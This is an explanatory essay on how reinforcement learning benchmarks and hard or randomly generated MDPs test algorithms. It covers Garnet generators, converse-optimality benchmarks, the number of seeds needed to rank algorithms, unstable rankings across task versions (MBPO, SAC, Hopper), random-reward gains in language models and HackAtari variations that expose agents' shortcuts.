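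At least one problem that researchers care about has the same form as the hidden-sequence problem. When a language model answers a mathematics question, it writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time, every choice leads to a different text, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal in any problem of this form. An action has a value above zero only if some continuation leads to a correct answer, so the greedy agent never enters a dead end while a correct answer is still possible.

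But the theorem also covers the hidden-sequence problem, so it doesn't show that the problems it covers are easy to learn. A program that picked tokens at random would almost never write a correct solution. Language models can learn these tasks because they start with a lot of knowledge from earlier training. A model that already answers a question correctly 5% of the time earns a reward about once in 20 attempts. The algorithm that He and colleagues built on their theorem also starts from a pretrained model. On competition mathematics, it beat existing methods by 8.2 points when each model had one attempt per question.

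### Reaching states and estimating values

Problems can be hard for different reasons. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) distinguishes between visitation complexity, the difficulty of visiting all the states, and estimation complexity, the difficulty of working out a good policy from the data collected.

A chain of 20 states is an example of the first. The agent has to go right 20 times in a row to earn a reward, and any move left sends it back to the start. In a 20-step episode, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, but R-MAX needs at most 800 steps in total. Once the agent has found the reward, there is nothing left to estimate. In the problem with 640 combinations, the agent can reach any branch in a few moves, but it needs a lot of data to learn which choice is best.

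Conserva and Rauber built Colosseum, a software package that measures both kinds of difficulty. It measures visitation difficulty with the diameter, which is the average number of steps an agent needs to travel by the best route between the two states that are furthest apart. It measures estimation difficulty with the environmental value norm, which is how much the value of the next state can vary after a single action.

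Neither measure is complete. *Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the value norm is zero in every deterministic MDP. By this measure, the hidden-sequence problem is as easy as possible.

In one gridworld experiment, Conserva and Rauber replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one increasingly often. The diameter rose sharply because deliberate movement became harder, while the value norm fell because neighbouring cells became more alike in value. They compared both measures with a well-tuned agent's regret, the reward it lost relative to the best policy. Regret rose less than one would expect from the diameter. When they enlarged the grid instead, regret rose faster than the diameter.

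Colosseum includes a benchmark of 20 MDPs for each of four settings, chosen to vary in diameter and value norm. In one setting, the agent learns without episodes and can never get permanently stuck. There, the algorithm UCRL2 had an average regret of 0.17 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1, compared with 0.85 for Q-learning. UCRL2's regret rose with both measures, while Q-learning's depended more on the value norm. Of the four neural-network agents, DQN was more sensitive to the diameter than to the value norm, and the other three were more sensitive to the value norm. Which of two problems is harder can therefore depend on the agent.

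### The case for studying the worst case

Abel and colleagues argue that the requirement that an algorithm do well on every MDP covers even chaotic ones that nobody should expect it to learn quickly. This requirement can draw attention away from what makes an algorithm work on the MDPs that matter.

The main reply is that designers often don't know which problem their algorithm will face. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes two ways to judge an algorithm across a family of unknown environments, by its average performance or by its worst. Calculating an average requires deciding how likely each environment is, as people do when they generate random MDPs. A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on that decision, and it holds even if an opponent picks the environment.

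*Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) concerns this kind of guarantee, where the largest total regret over a class of MDPs grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average regret per episode then shrinks towards zero on every MDP in the class. But the guarantee covers only that class, so it may not apply if, say, the agent can't observe the full state.

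Hard problems can also expose a specific weakness. Many successful agents use ε-greedy exploration: they usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, note that this works well on many practical problems, although in the worst case the data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The 20-state chain shows why, since every random move to the left undoes the agent's progress. Researchers also use other small problems, such as RiverSwim and Baird's counterexample, to expose specific weaknesses.

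*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a hard problem to examine what an agent loses when it is rewarded only for the final outcome. The problem's episodes have two steps, and the agent already knows how actions change the state. Even so, the number of episodes needed to learn from the final outcome alone can grow exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. Feedback on each step avoids this. The paper also shows that the two kinds of feedback are almost equally good when one fixed set of data can cover the states and actions that any policy would visit. The hard problem therefore shows that some such condition is necessary, but not how often real tasks violate it.

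### Bounds that depend on the problem

Theorists have also responded by proving bounds that are smaller for easier MDPs. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) gives a regret bound that depends on how much the value of the next state varies. For a chain with N states and A actions, this bound on regret over K episodes grows as √(NAK), whereas the worst-case bound grows as √(N³AK). With 20 states and many episodes, the first bound is about 20 times smaller. Since chains are a standard example of a hard problem, Zanette and Brunskill suggest that truly pathological MDPs may be even rarer than expected.

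Other bounds depend on the gap in expected return between the best action and the alternatives. When this gap is large, an agent needs less data to identify the best action. But Conserva and Rauber point out that when every gap is small, a nearly optimal policy is easy to find, because no mistake lowers the return much. Whether small gaps make a problem hard therefore depends on whether the goal is the best policy or a nearly optimal one. Theorists are still refining these results, and *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) combines gaps with variance.

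A bound that depends on the problem can still be far too pessimistic. Dann and colleagues derived such a bound for simple exploration methods such as ε-greedy. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan give an example in which going left at every step earns a total of T and going right at every step earns T − 1. GORP solves this easily, because going left looks better from the start. Dann and colleagues' bound still grows exponentially with T, because they can't rule out that the agent first settles on going right and then has to change all its actions at once.

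These measures are also hard to calculate for a new problem. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a complete table of states to calculate the effective horizon. Abel and colleagues propose measuring the share of deterministic policies that fall at or below a chosen value, but prove that calculating this exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends looking for structure in the problem and using the guarantee for the narrowest class that fits. A small, finite MDP has the tightest guarantees. If a linear model with 50 known features can describe the rewards and transitions of an environment with a million states, the guarantee can depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. The guarantee doesn't apply unless the real environment has this structure, so somebody has to check that it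 does.

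## What do randomly generated problems test?

Researchers can test an algorithm on many problems that a program draws at random, instead of on the hardest problem they can construct, and average the results. This prevents anyone from picking problems to suit an algorithm, and a computer can solve a small random MDP exactly. But in most random MDPs, an action's effects fade within a few steps, unlike in a maze or a programming job. Random problems are useful for checking code and theorems, but results on them are weak evidence about how well an algorithm will plan a long task.

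### The Garnet generator

The best-known generator is Garnet. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, write a Garnet problem as G(S, A, b), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and b the branching factor. Their program builds it in three steps:

1. For each pair of a state and an action, it picks b different next states at random.
2. It cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at b − 1 random points and uses the lengths of the pieces as the probabilities of those next states. With b = 3 and cuts at 0.2 and 0.7, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.
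3. It picks 10% of the states and gives each a random reward between 1 and 2. The other states give 0.

Geist and colleagues describe these problems as abstract but representative of what people might encounter in practice. Chelu and Precup (2024) repeat the claim almost word for word in *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent*.

Using a generator addresses one objection to ranking algorithms. Patterson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that one algorithm is generally better than another without first defining the set of problems. A generator defines this set in a few lines of code, and researchers can draw as many samples from it as they like. But Patterson and colleagues also compare ranking algorithms on a benchmark to generalising from a biased distribution. If Garnets differ systematically from other tasks, drawing more of them won't remove that bias.

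### How much does an action change?

Suppose first that b = S, so that any action can lead to any state. Let σ be the standard deviation of the states' values. The expected future value of an action is a weighted average of all S values, and averages of many numbers differ little from one another. With randomly cut probabilities, the standard deviation of this average from one action to another is

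σ / √(S + 1)

With 100 states, this is a tenth of σ, and with 10,000 states it is a hundredth. So if rewards depend on the action, the agent should choose mostly by immediate reward.

The choice of action hardly matters in a large random problem under the reward rule above, which depends only on the state. An agent that acts at random earns an average reward of 0.15 per step. With four actions, always taking the best one raises this by roughly 30% when there are 100 states and by about 3% when there are 10,000. Looking further ahead adds almost nothing, so these problems have a short effective horizon.

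If b is much smaller than S, more of the difference between actions survives:

σ × √(2 / (b + 1))

This is 82% of σ for b = 2 and 58% for b = 5. But each further step shrinks the difference by about the same factor, because each possible next state leads to b others. If the agent follows a fixed policy after its first action, about a fifth of that action's influence on the expected reward remains after three steps with b = 5, or after eight steps with b = 2. In a deterministic gridworld, an agent that moves one cell to the right and then stays put is still in that cell a thousand steps later.

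Distances between states in a Garnet are also short. An agent can be in up to bⁿ states after n steps, so it can reach most of the S states in about ln S / ln b steps. For 1,000 states and b = 5, that is 4.3 steps. A 32 by 32 grid has about as many states, but its opposite corners are 62 moves apart, and two random cells are 21 moves apart on average. Garnets therefore have no equivalent of a task in which an agent must fetch a key from one end of a building to unlock a door at the other.

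The spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly an agent's starting point stops mattering. When the gap is small, the share of time spent in each state settles slowly (Tarbouriech and Lazaric, 2019, *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*). For an agent that moves at random on the 32 by 32 grid, the gap is about 0.0024, and the most persistent trace of its starting point takes about 290 steps to halve. In the Garnet with b = 5, the shrinking factor of 0.58 suggests a gap of about 0.4, which would halve the trace in less than two steps.

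### When the generator may affect the result

Geist and colleagues used Garnets to compare two ways of searching for a policy. One maximises the policy's average value over a chosen distribution of starting states. The other minimises the Bellman residual, which is how much the policy's value could rise if the agent took the best action now and followed the policy afterwards. The known guarantees for both methods weaken when the chosen states differ from those the optimal policy visits.

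In the experiments, minimising the residual worked well only when the two sets of states matched. Maximising the value worked well with any choice of starting states, although the guarantee gave no reason to expect this.

Part of this robustness may come from the generator. The first experiment used 100 problems with 30 states, four actions and b = 2, and a discount factor of 0.99, which gives weight to rewards about 100 steps ahead. The influence of the starting state falls to about an eighth within ten steps, so an agent that starts in the wrong place soon reaches the states that matter, whereas in a long corridor it might never reach them. The result is good evidence that the two methods differ on Garnets, but showing that the starting states matter little in general would require repeating the experiment on problems where states are many steps apart.

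Chelu and Precup's experiments show that a conclusion can depend on the generator's settings. They added momentum to a method of improving policies, so that each update also pushes the policy further in the direction of the previous update. On sets of 50 random MDPs, momentum helped more when b, the number of successors per action, was small and when the discount factor was close to 1. Both settings make the consequences of an action matter for longer. Tests on only random MDPs with a large b would have shown a smaller benefit.

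### Checking code and theorems

A theorem about all finite MDPs has to hold on every random one. For example, Geist and colleagues prove that

value lost ≤ (mismatch / (1 − γ)) × Bellman residual

where the mismatch measures how far the chosen states differ from those the optimal policy visits. On a problem with 30 states, a computer can calculate every term exactly. It can therefore check the inequality on thousands of Garnets, and a single violation beyond rounding error would reveal a mistake in the proof or the code.

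Random problems are good at exposing coding errors because they are irregular. In an open gridworld, an agent that can move from one cell to another can also move back, so a program that reads the transition table backwards can still calculate the right values for an agent that moves at random. In a Garnet, the same mistake gives wrong values almost at once.

A long run without a violation is weaker evidence. Random draws almost never produce the special structure of a hard problem such as the 20-state chain. If a theorem fails only on such problems, a random search will probably miss the failure.

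### Changing one property at a time

Generators also let researchers vary one property of a problem and hold the others fixed. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides small random problems with settings for the delay before a reward, the share of behaviour that earns rewards, random noise, irrelevant information and several other properties.

One setting gives rewards for sequences of states instead of single states. In the experiments, a problem has eight states, two of which end the episode. The other six allow 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 sequences of three different states. At a reward density of 0.25, 30 of these sequences earn a reward. With an added delay of one step, an agent has to remember its last four observations and actions to act optimally. If an algorithm succeeds without the delay but fails with it, the delay is the likely cause.

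Another setting adds the distances between states that Garnets lack. The states are in groups around a ring, and every action leads only to the next group. With ten groups, an agent needs up to ten steps to reach a given state.

These experiments take little compute. Training DQN for 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop, so 50 runs took half an hour. A single DQN run on Atari took four days of processor time.

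At least one finding carried over to harder tasks. In a simple task of moving an object to a target, performance depended strongly on how much simulated time passed between the agent's decisions. Rajan and colleagues then tuned this interval in more complex robot simulations and in some cases doubled the performance obtained with the default. The effect was smaller in Pusher and Reacher, two of the simpler robot tasks. Results from the simple task helped identify which setting to examine, but experiments in the robot simulations were needed to measure its effect there.

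### Problems built backwards from a solution

A computer can solve a small MDP by working through a table of its states, but it can't do this for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Converse optimality avoids this difficulty by having the designer choose the optimal values first and then construct an environment for which they are correct. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, March 2026) extended the method to environments with random noise.

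For example, suppose that the state s and the action a are single numbers, and that the agent minimises cost instead of maximising reward. Each step costs 3s² + 2a², the discount factor is 0.5, and the next state is f(s) + a. The designer wants the lowest possible total cost from state s to be 4s², and has to find an f that makes this true. The best action is −f(s)/2, which makes the next state f(s)/2 and the total cost 3s² + f(s)². This equals 4s² whenever f(s)² = s².

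So the designer can set f(s) to either s or −s, choosing the sign separately for each state. The agent then faces an irregular environment whose exact solution the designer knows. If the state has several dimensions, the designer can rotate it by an angle that varies from place to place, which gives much richer behaviour. Adding Gaussian noise raises the total cost by a constant and leaves the best action unchanged.

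Ibrahim and colleagues built two families of problems this way, one resembling a robot arm with several joints and the other a wheeled vehicle that responds to commands with a delay. Before releasing a problem, their software checks the solution at many test points and simulates the optimal policy to confirm that the system stays stable. The team then trained five standard algorithms on these problems. The table shows the results converted to average cost as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, so a perfect score would be 1.

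| Algorithm | Arm, varied starting states | Arm, one starting state | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 330 | 66 | 17 |
| TD3 | 60 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| SAC | 170 | 1,500 | 7,800 |
| DDPG | 2,300 | 650 | 15,000 |
| A2C | 2,400 | 1,100 | 5,600 |

An ordinary benchmark would show that PPO won two of the three comparisons, but not that its cost was still far above the optimum. The ratios exaggerate the practical loss where the optimal cost is close to zero, as it seems to be on the vehicle task, where PPO's average loss was only about 3 in absolute terms. The averages are also uncertain. PPO's 95% interval on the vehicle task is about 6 to 32.

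The results don't establish that PPO is the best algorithm for such vehicles, because PPO and A2C had much more training experience on that task than the other three algorithms. A2C still did badly despite the extra experience. Settings can also matter as much as the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN failed on the Lunar Lander task with default settings but did very well after a little tuning.

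Because Ibrahim and colleagues knew the optimum, they also found an effect that scores alone would not show. When they made the arm's controls stronger, the lowest possible cost fell, but the gap between it and the trained agents' cost grew. The gap grew because stronger controls also magnify an agent's mistakes.

*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, includes these results in a broader account. It describes PPO as near the optimum on the vehicle task, which is true only in comparison with the other algorithms.

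They also report an earlier experiment on 160 unstable control problems. It compared two versions of PPO that differed only in the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the neural network's weights. Each version trained on 80 problems, and the variance of the ratio of its cost to the optimum was calculated. The two variances differed by a factor of 2.59. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the ratios were normally distributed, but such ratios often include a few extreme values, which makes this test less reliable. The experiment compares how consistent the optimisers are across problems and does not show which is better on average.

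The March problems have smooth, bowl-shaped optimal costs and give the agent feedback at every step, so they don't test whether it can find a rare reward. The October paper extends the method to problems in which the best action changes abruptly at a boundary, and to problems that the agent only partly observes. For partly observed problems, the fair comparison is with the best policy that has the same information. Otherwise the measured gap would combine the effect of missing information with the agent's failure to learn.

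### Rewards for matching a preset action

*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) specifies the optimal policy more directly. A randomly generated neural network assigns a best action to every state, and the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to that action. A separate random rule determines the next state. Researchers can change the number of state and action dimensions, the complexity of the optimal policy and how often the agent receives reward.

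In this design, a perfect agent earns the full reward in every state, so the best action never depends on which state it leads to. The environments test whether an algorithm can learn a complicated mapping from states to actions, and whether it can do so from delayed rewards, but not whether it can accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

The scoring also has a small flaw. In the standard version, with four action dimensions, an agent that always chooses the middle of the action range should earn about 12 points out of a possible 100, although Pleiss and colleagues state that it would earn nothing. They set the reward to zero for any action no closer than an average guess, so the agent earns reward on the roughly half of steps where it is closer than average and loses none on the rest.

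Pleiss and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and TD3 with default settings, ten times for each configuration. PPO handled long intervals between rewards best, but its performance fell more than the others' when only nearly correct actions earned a reward. SAC was the most robust to larger numbers of dimensions. TD3 did very well on simple versions, but its performance fell fastest as the number of dimensions grew. Pleiss and colleagues ran these experiments to confirm that known algorithms behave as expected, not to make new discoveries.

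Because the network gives a best action even for states outside the training range, they could also measure how well agents generalise. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% just outside the range and 5.1% in the most distant region they tested. Agents that were more accurate inside the range tended to lose more outside it. The figures for distant states may overstate how well agents generalise, because the best actions there may sit at the limits of the action range, and an agent can match those by pushing its actions to the limit without having learned much.

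## What does a win on a benchmark show?

If an environment has no errors and method A scores higher in it than method B over enough runs, the result shows that A is better on those tasks with those settings. It is much weaker evidence that A would win on other tasks, that A's new idea caused the win, or that the trained agent has a general ability. Many well-known papers report too few runs to show even which method is better on the tasks tested.

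### How many runs a ranking needs

Two runs of the same algorithm give different scores because the program draws random numbers, for example to set the starting weights of a neural network and to choose exploratory actions. A number called the seed determines these draws, so researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds and average the results.

Jordan and colleagues measured how many seeds are needed to rank algorithms reliably. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 classic environments, more than 37 million runs in total, to closely approximate each algorithm's true average score. They then simulated ordinary experiments by randomly drawing between 10 and 1,000 of these runs per algorithm-environment pair and calculating 95% confidence intervals for each algorithm's overall score. They did this 1,000 times for each number of runs and counted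 how often the intervals missed the true score.

A 95% confidence interval should miss the true value in no more than 5% of experiments, but with few seeds the intervals could miss more often. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on them with fewer than 100 seeds for each pair of algorithm and environment. Even with 100 seeds, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, which is too wide to separate algorithms with similar scores. Jordan and colleagues also tried weighting the environments so that no algorithm could come first just because the weights suited it. Finding the best algorithm could then take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm was better in every environment.

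Highly cited papers often use 1, 3 or 5 seeds, so using 100 would take at least 20 times as much computing. Running two algorithms with 100 seeds each on five Atari games would take about 11 years of processor time, at four days per DQN run.

The number of seeds depends heavily on the size of the difference. Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two methods, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If σ is the standard deviation of the score from one seed to the next, they need roughly

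seeds per method ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a σ of about 5 percentage points. At that σ, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes 99. For a gain of 20 points, the formula gives a single seed, but one run isn't enough to estimate σ.

A few runs can also agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from 3 and 20 seeds. With 3 seeds, the intervals overlapped for most of training, and the order of the methods was unclear. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to be similar. Someone who saw only those three runs would have been too confident.

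Language models add another source of noise, because the same trained model can give different answers each time it is run on a test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The variation was largest on two competitions with only 30 and 40 questions. On the 30-question test, AIME 2024, one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

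They also retested small models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but in the retest one of these models scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. Among the models trained from that same starting model, only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0%, showed clear gains across the benchmarks. Other models, which had started from less heavily trained versions, did improve significantly. The results date from April 2025 and cover only small models, so they are weak evidence of what larger training runs achieve now.

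More seeds can't make up for too few tasks. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory on 64 gridworld maps. Estimating the gap between the agents to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only those maps, but 178 if it covers maps of that kind in general. No number of seeds is enough to estimate the memoryless agent's success rate on such maps in general that precisely. The 64 maps differ too much from one another, so more maps would be needed.

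### Does the ranking hold on other tasks?

Researchers often test on only some of the Atari games to save computing time. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later agent that adds several improvements to DQN, on different selections of games. The ranking could change with the selection, so a paper's choice of games can decide which agent looks better.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that an algorithm other than the overall winner came first 24.7% of the time on subsets of ten from its 57 data sets for continuous control, and 15.45% of the time on subsets of 20. Rankings can also depend on the length of training. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) found that the ranking of Atari algorithms after 200 million frames does not carry over to a benchmark that allows just under two hours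 of play.

Algorithms can rank differently on two versions of what seems to be the same task. Voelcker and colleagues tested four algorithms on two versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one from OpenAI's Gym and the other from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both use the MuJoCo physics simulator, but the robot in the DeepMind version has an extra joint. The DeepMind version also keeps the reward per step between 0 and 1 and continues an episode after the robot falls, whereas in Gym a fall ends the episode.

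Two of the algorithms, MBPO and ALM, are model-based, which means they learn to predict what the environment will do and train partly on these predictions. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns only from real experience. DIAYN receives no reward for the task and tries to learn a set of skills that are easy to tell apart.

| Algorithm | Gym Hopper | DeepMind Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | Struggles |
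| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Gets no reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | Gets no reward |
| DIAYN | Learns a variety of movements | Learns static poses |

Voelcker and colleagues used 30 seeds for the three algorithms that learn from rewards, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A paper could recommend the model-based methods if it used only the Gym version, but would recommend SAC if it used only the DeepMind version. A newer model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind task, so these results don't show that model-based methods can't learn it.

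The rule about falling over explains only part of the difference. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gym version, SAC and ALM did about as well as before, but MBPO struggled. The rule seems to matter a lot for DIAYN. Without it, the robot can collapse into a different position for each skill and stay there, and these positions are easy to tell apart. DIAYN's original results on Hopper therefore depended on this rule as well as on the algorithm.

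Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found in *Stealing That Free Lunch* that the problem extends well beyond one robot. They tested MBPO on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, with six seeds per task. MBPO consistently beat SAC in Gym, but in at least six of the DeepMind tasks it never improved on its initial random policy. MBPO is SAC plus training on predicted experience, so the predicted experience must have caused the failure. About 1,000 papers had cited MBPO by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two that had tested it on the DeepMind tasks.

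### What caused the win?

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil first concluded that the gap was fundamental, because none of the standard remedies closed it. A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), they traced it to two details of how MBPO learns to predict.

MBPO trains one network to predict both the change in the state and the reward. If the two have very different scales, the network may learn to predict the smaller one poorly. Suppose a number describing the state changes by 10 and the reward is 1. A 10% error in predicting the change then adds as much to the total squared error as predicting a reward of zero. On a DeepMind task in which a humanoid robot has to stand up, the network predicted rewards close to zero even when the real ones were much higher. MBPO trains mostly on predicted experience, so it learned to assign low values to all its actions.

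Putting the states and rewards on the same scale solved this problem. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also had the network predict the next state directly instead of the change in state, which made its predictions more reliable. With both fixes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, and it still did well in Gym. The earlier Gym scores had shown that MBPO worked in Gym, but not that its success depended on the scale of the states and rewards.

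A win can also come from something that the paper doesn't mention. In the 2018 paper that introduced SAC, SAC beat an older algorithm, DDPG, at making the simulated robot HalfCheetah run. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, using 30 seeds instead of the original five. When they followed the paper's description, SAC's average score was lower than the published one, and its scores varied more.

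The published code included several details that the paper had left out, such as an exploration phase in which the agent acts completely at random for the first 10,000 steps. When Patterson and colleagues added this phase, SAC's average closely matched the published result, though the scores still varied more than in the paper. They got closer still by keeping only the best five of their 30 seeds, an option that some related software made easy. If scores follow a normal distribution, this selection raises the average by nearly one and a half standard deviations. The match doesn't prove that the original researchers selected seeds, and the narrower spread in their results may instead come from their smaller number of runs.

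The time-limit error may also have held DDPG back. It seems to be present in one of the two programs the original team could have used. Patterson and colleagues then gave DDPG better settings and a simpler kind of random exploration. When neither algorithm had the exploration phase, DDPG was at least competitive with SAC on this task and probably better. Adding the phase significantly improved both algorithms.

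The published gap is not good evidence for SAC's main idea, rewarding the agent for varied behaviour, because at least part of the gap came from the exploration phase and the poorly tuned baseline. The re-run doesn't show that SAC is a poor algorithm, since it covers only one task and the benefits of the simpler exploration became known only around the time of the SAC paper.

Poor tuning has made other comparisons misleading. Castro gives the example of SimPLe, a model-based method whose developers reported that it beat Rainbow when agents had little experience of each Atari game. A later study found that a properly tuned Rainbow was much better than SimPLe.

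In language models, even a large gain after training may have little to do with the reward. Gupta and Joshi review experiments in which researchers trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Without the random-reward experiment, readers could easily have credited the whole 29.1 points to feedback about which answers were right.

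The gain from random rewards mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 test, and models from two other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) favours this explanation, and found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on a new set of problems. Other researchers think the training algorithm strengthens behaviours the model already has, such as code-style reasoning. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

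### Can an agent that wins at Pong play Pong?

An agent can earn its score fairly and still lack the ability people infer from it. In the Atari version of Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that trained agents use this shortcut, and Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar weaknesses in other games.

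HackAtari is a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, made by changing values in the console's memory while a game runs. In one variation of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. A player who watches the ball should find this no harder than the original. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, one removes the monkeys and falling coconuts.

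Delfosse and colleagues used one variation of each of 15 games for their main comparison. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variations, and the others did worse. About 130 people each played one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. People did better on the variation in 13 of the games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents' scores fell even further.

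Delfosse and colleagues chose these 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do well. People also played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. But a broader test with about 30 variations of 17 games also found large drops for every type of agent. In that test, IMPALA's average was still above that of expert human players on the original games.

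The drops show that these agents' skill doesn't carry over well to small changes, but they don't always show why. In Pong, the researchers can identify the information the agent was using. When an agent fails because an object has changed colour, it may never have learned that colour doesn't matter. People know this before they start, but the agents had seen only one version of each game. Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw image. These agents handled colour changes well, but most changes to the rules still caused large drops.

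A high score in Pong shows that an agent can beat the standard opponent, but not that it follows the ball or could beat an opponent that moves differently.

### Why benchmarks are still useful

Benchmarks have nevertheless helped researchers make real progress. DQN needed 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, to reach its published results in 2015. By 2023, according to Castro, an agent could exceed human performance on the Atari benchmark with just under two hours of play per game, about a five-hundredth as much. A lucky choice of seeds can't explain an improvement that large. Many small gains along the way may have been noise, but researchers could still use the benchmark to detect the large ones.

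Rankings can also be much more stable than they were for Hopper. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that models that do better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also tend to do better on many other image collections. Researchers built a deliberately different data set of the same size, called ImageNot, and trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch. The models' accuracy differed between the two data sets, but they ranked in the same order.

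Reinforcement learning may be less stable than image classification because an agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from. An agent that falls over early and never gets up collects little useful experience, so a small change in the rules can greatly affect what it learns. Rankings of image classifiers are therefore weak evidence that rankings of reinforcement learning algorithms will transfer.

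*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports more direct evidence from one language model, which improved on all six benchmarks tested after training on coding tasks. It gained 4.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also gained more than 14 points on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks are software projects that take several hours, although its training included nothing similar. The model solved only four more tasks on SWE-Marathon, but the improvement across all six benchmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

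This result supports a claim about the trained model, which is what someone choosing a model needs to know. Showing that the training method reliably produces such gains would take more training runs, because a second run might turn out differently.

Benchmarks are also useful as sanity checks. Comparing a new algorithm with the well-known results on Mountain Car, for example, can show that it learns far too slowly. Jordan and colleagues would use benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside a small controlled experiment. Such checks need fewer runs than a ranking because they support a weaker claim. A few runs of MBPO on the DeepMind tasks would have shown that it had a serious problem, years before anyone found the cause.

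## How do you choose a task that tests the claim?

To find out why MBPO failed, researchers had to run experiments that changed one detail of the algorithm at a time. A claim about why a method works or what an agent can do needs similar controlled experiments, on tasks that could show the claim is wrong.

### Races and controlled experiments

Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, compared most experiments on algorithms to track meets. A researcher races a new algorithm against older ones on standard problems and publishes the result if it wins. Hooker called this competitive testing and wanted more controlled experiments, which he called scientific testing. A winning program usually contains every clever device its developers could think of, so the race can't show which device mattered. Hooker pointed out that structural engineers would learn very little if they only built whole bridges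 and compared their strength.

Hooker's field was search algorithms, and the main example comes from logic. The problem is to set each variable to true or false so that every formula in a set is true. A search program sets one variable, simplifies the formulas, moves to another variable and backtracks when it gets stuck. Its branching rule determines which variable to try next, and some rules work much better than others.

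Hooker and V. Vinay considered two explanations for why a rule works well. It might lead to subproblems that are more likely to have a solution, or it might simplify the subproblems as much as possible. They built mathematical models of both explanations, used them to predict which rules would do better, and tested the rules in plain programs that differed only in the rule. The results contradicted the first explanation and agreed with the second. The programs were slower than the best published ones because they left out devices that would have hidden the effect of the rule. Hooker noted that the study therefore contributed nothing by the usual standard.

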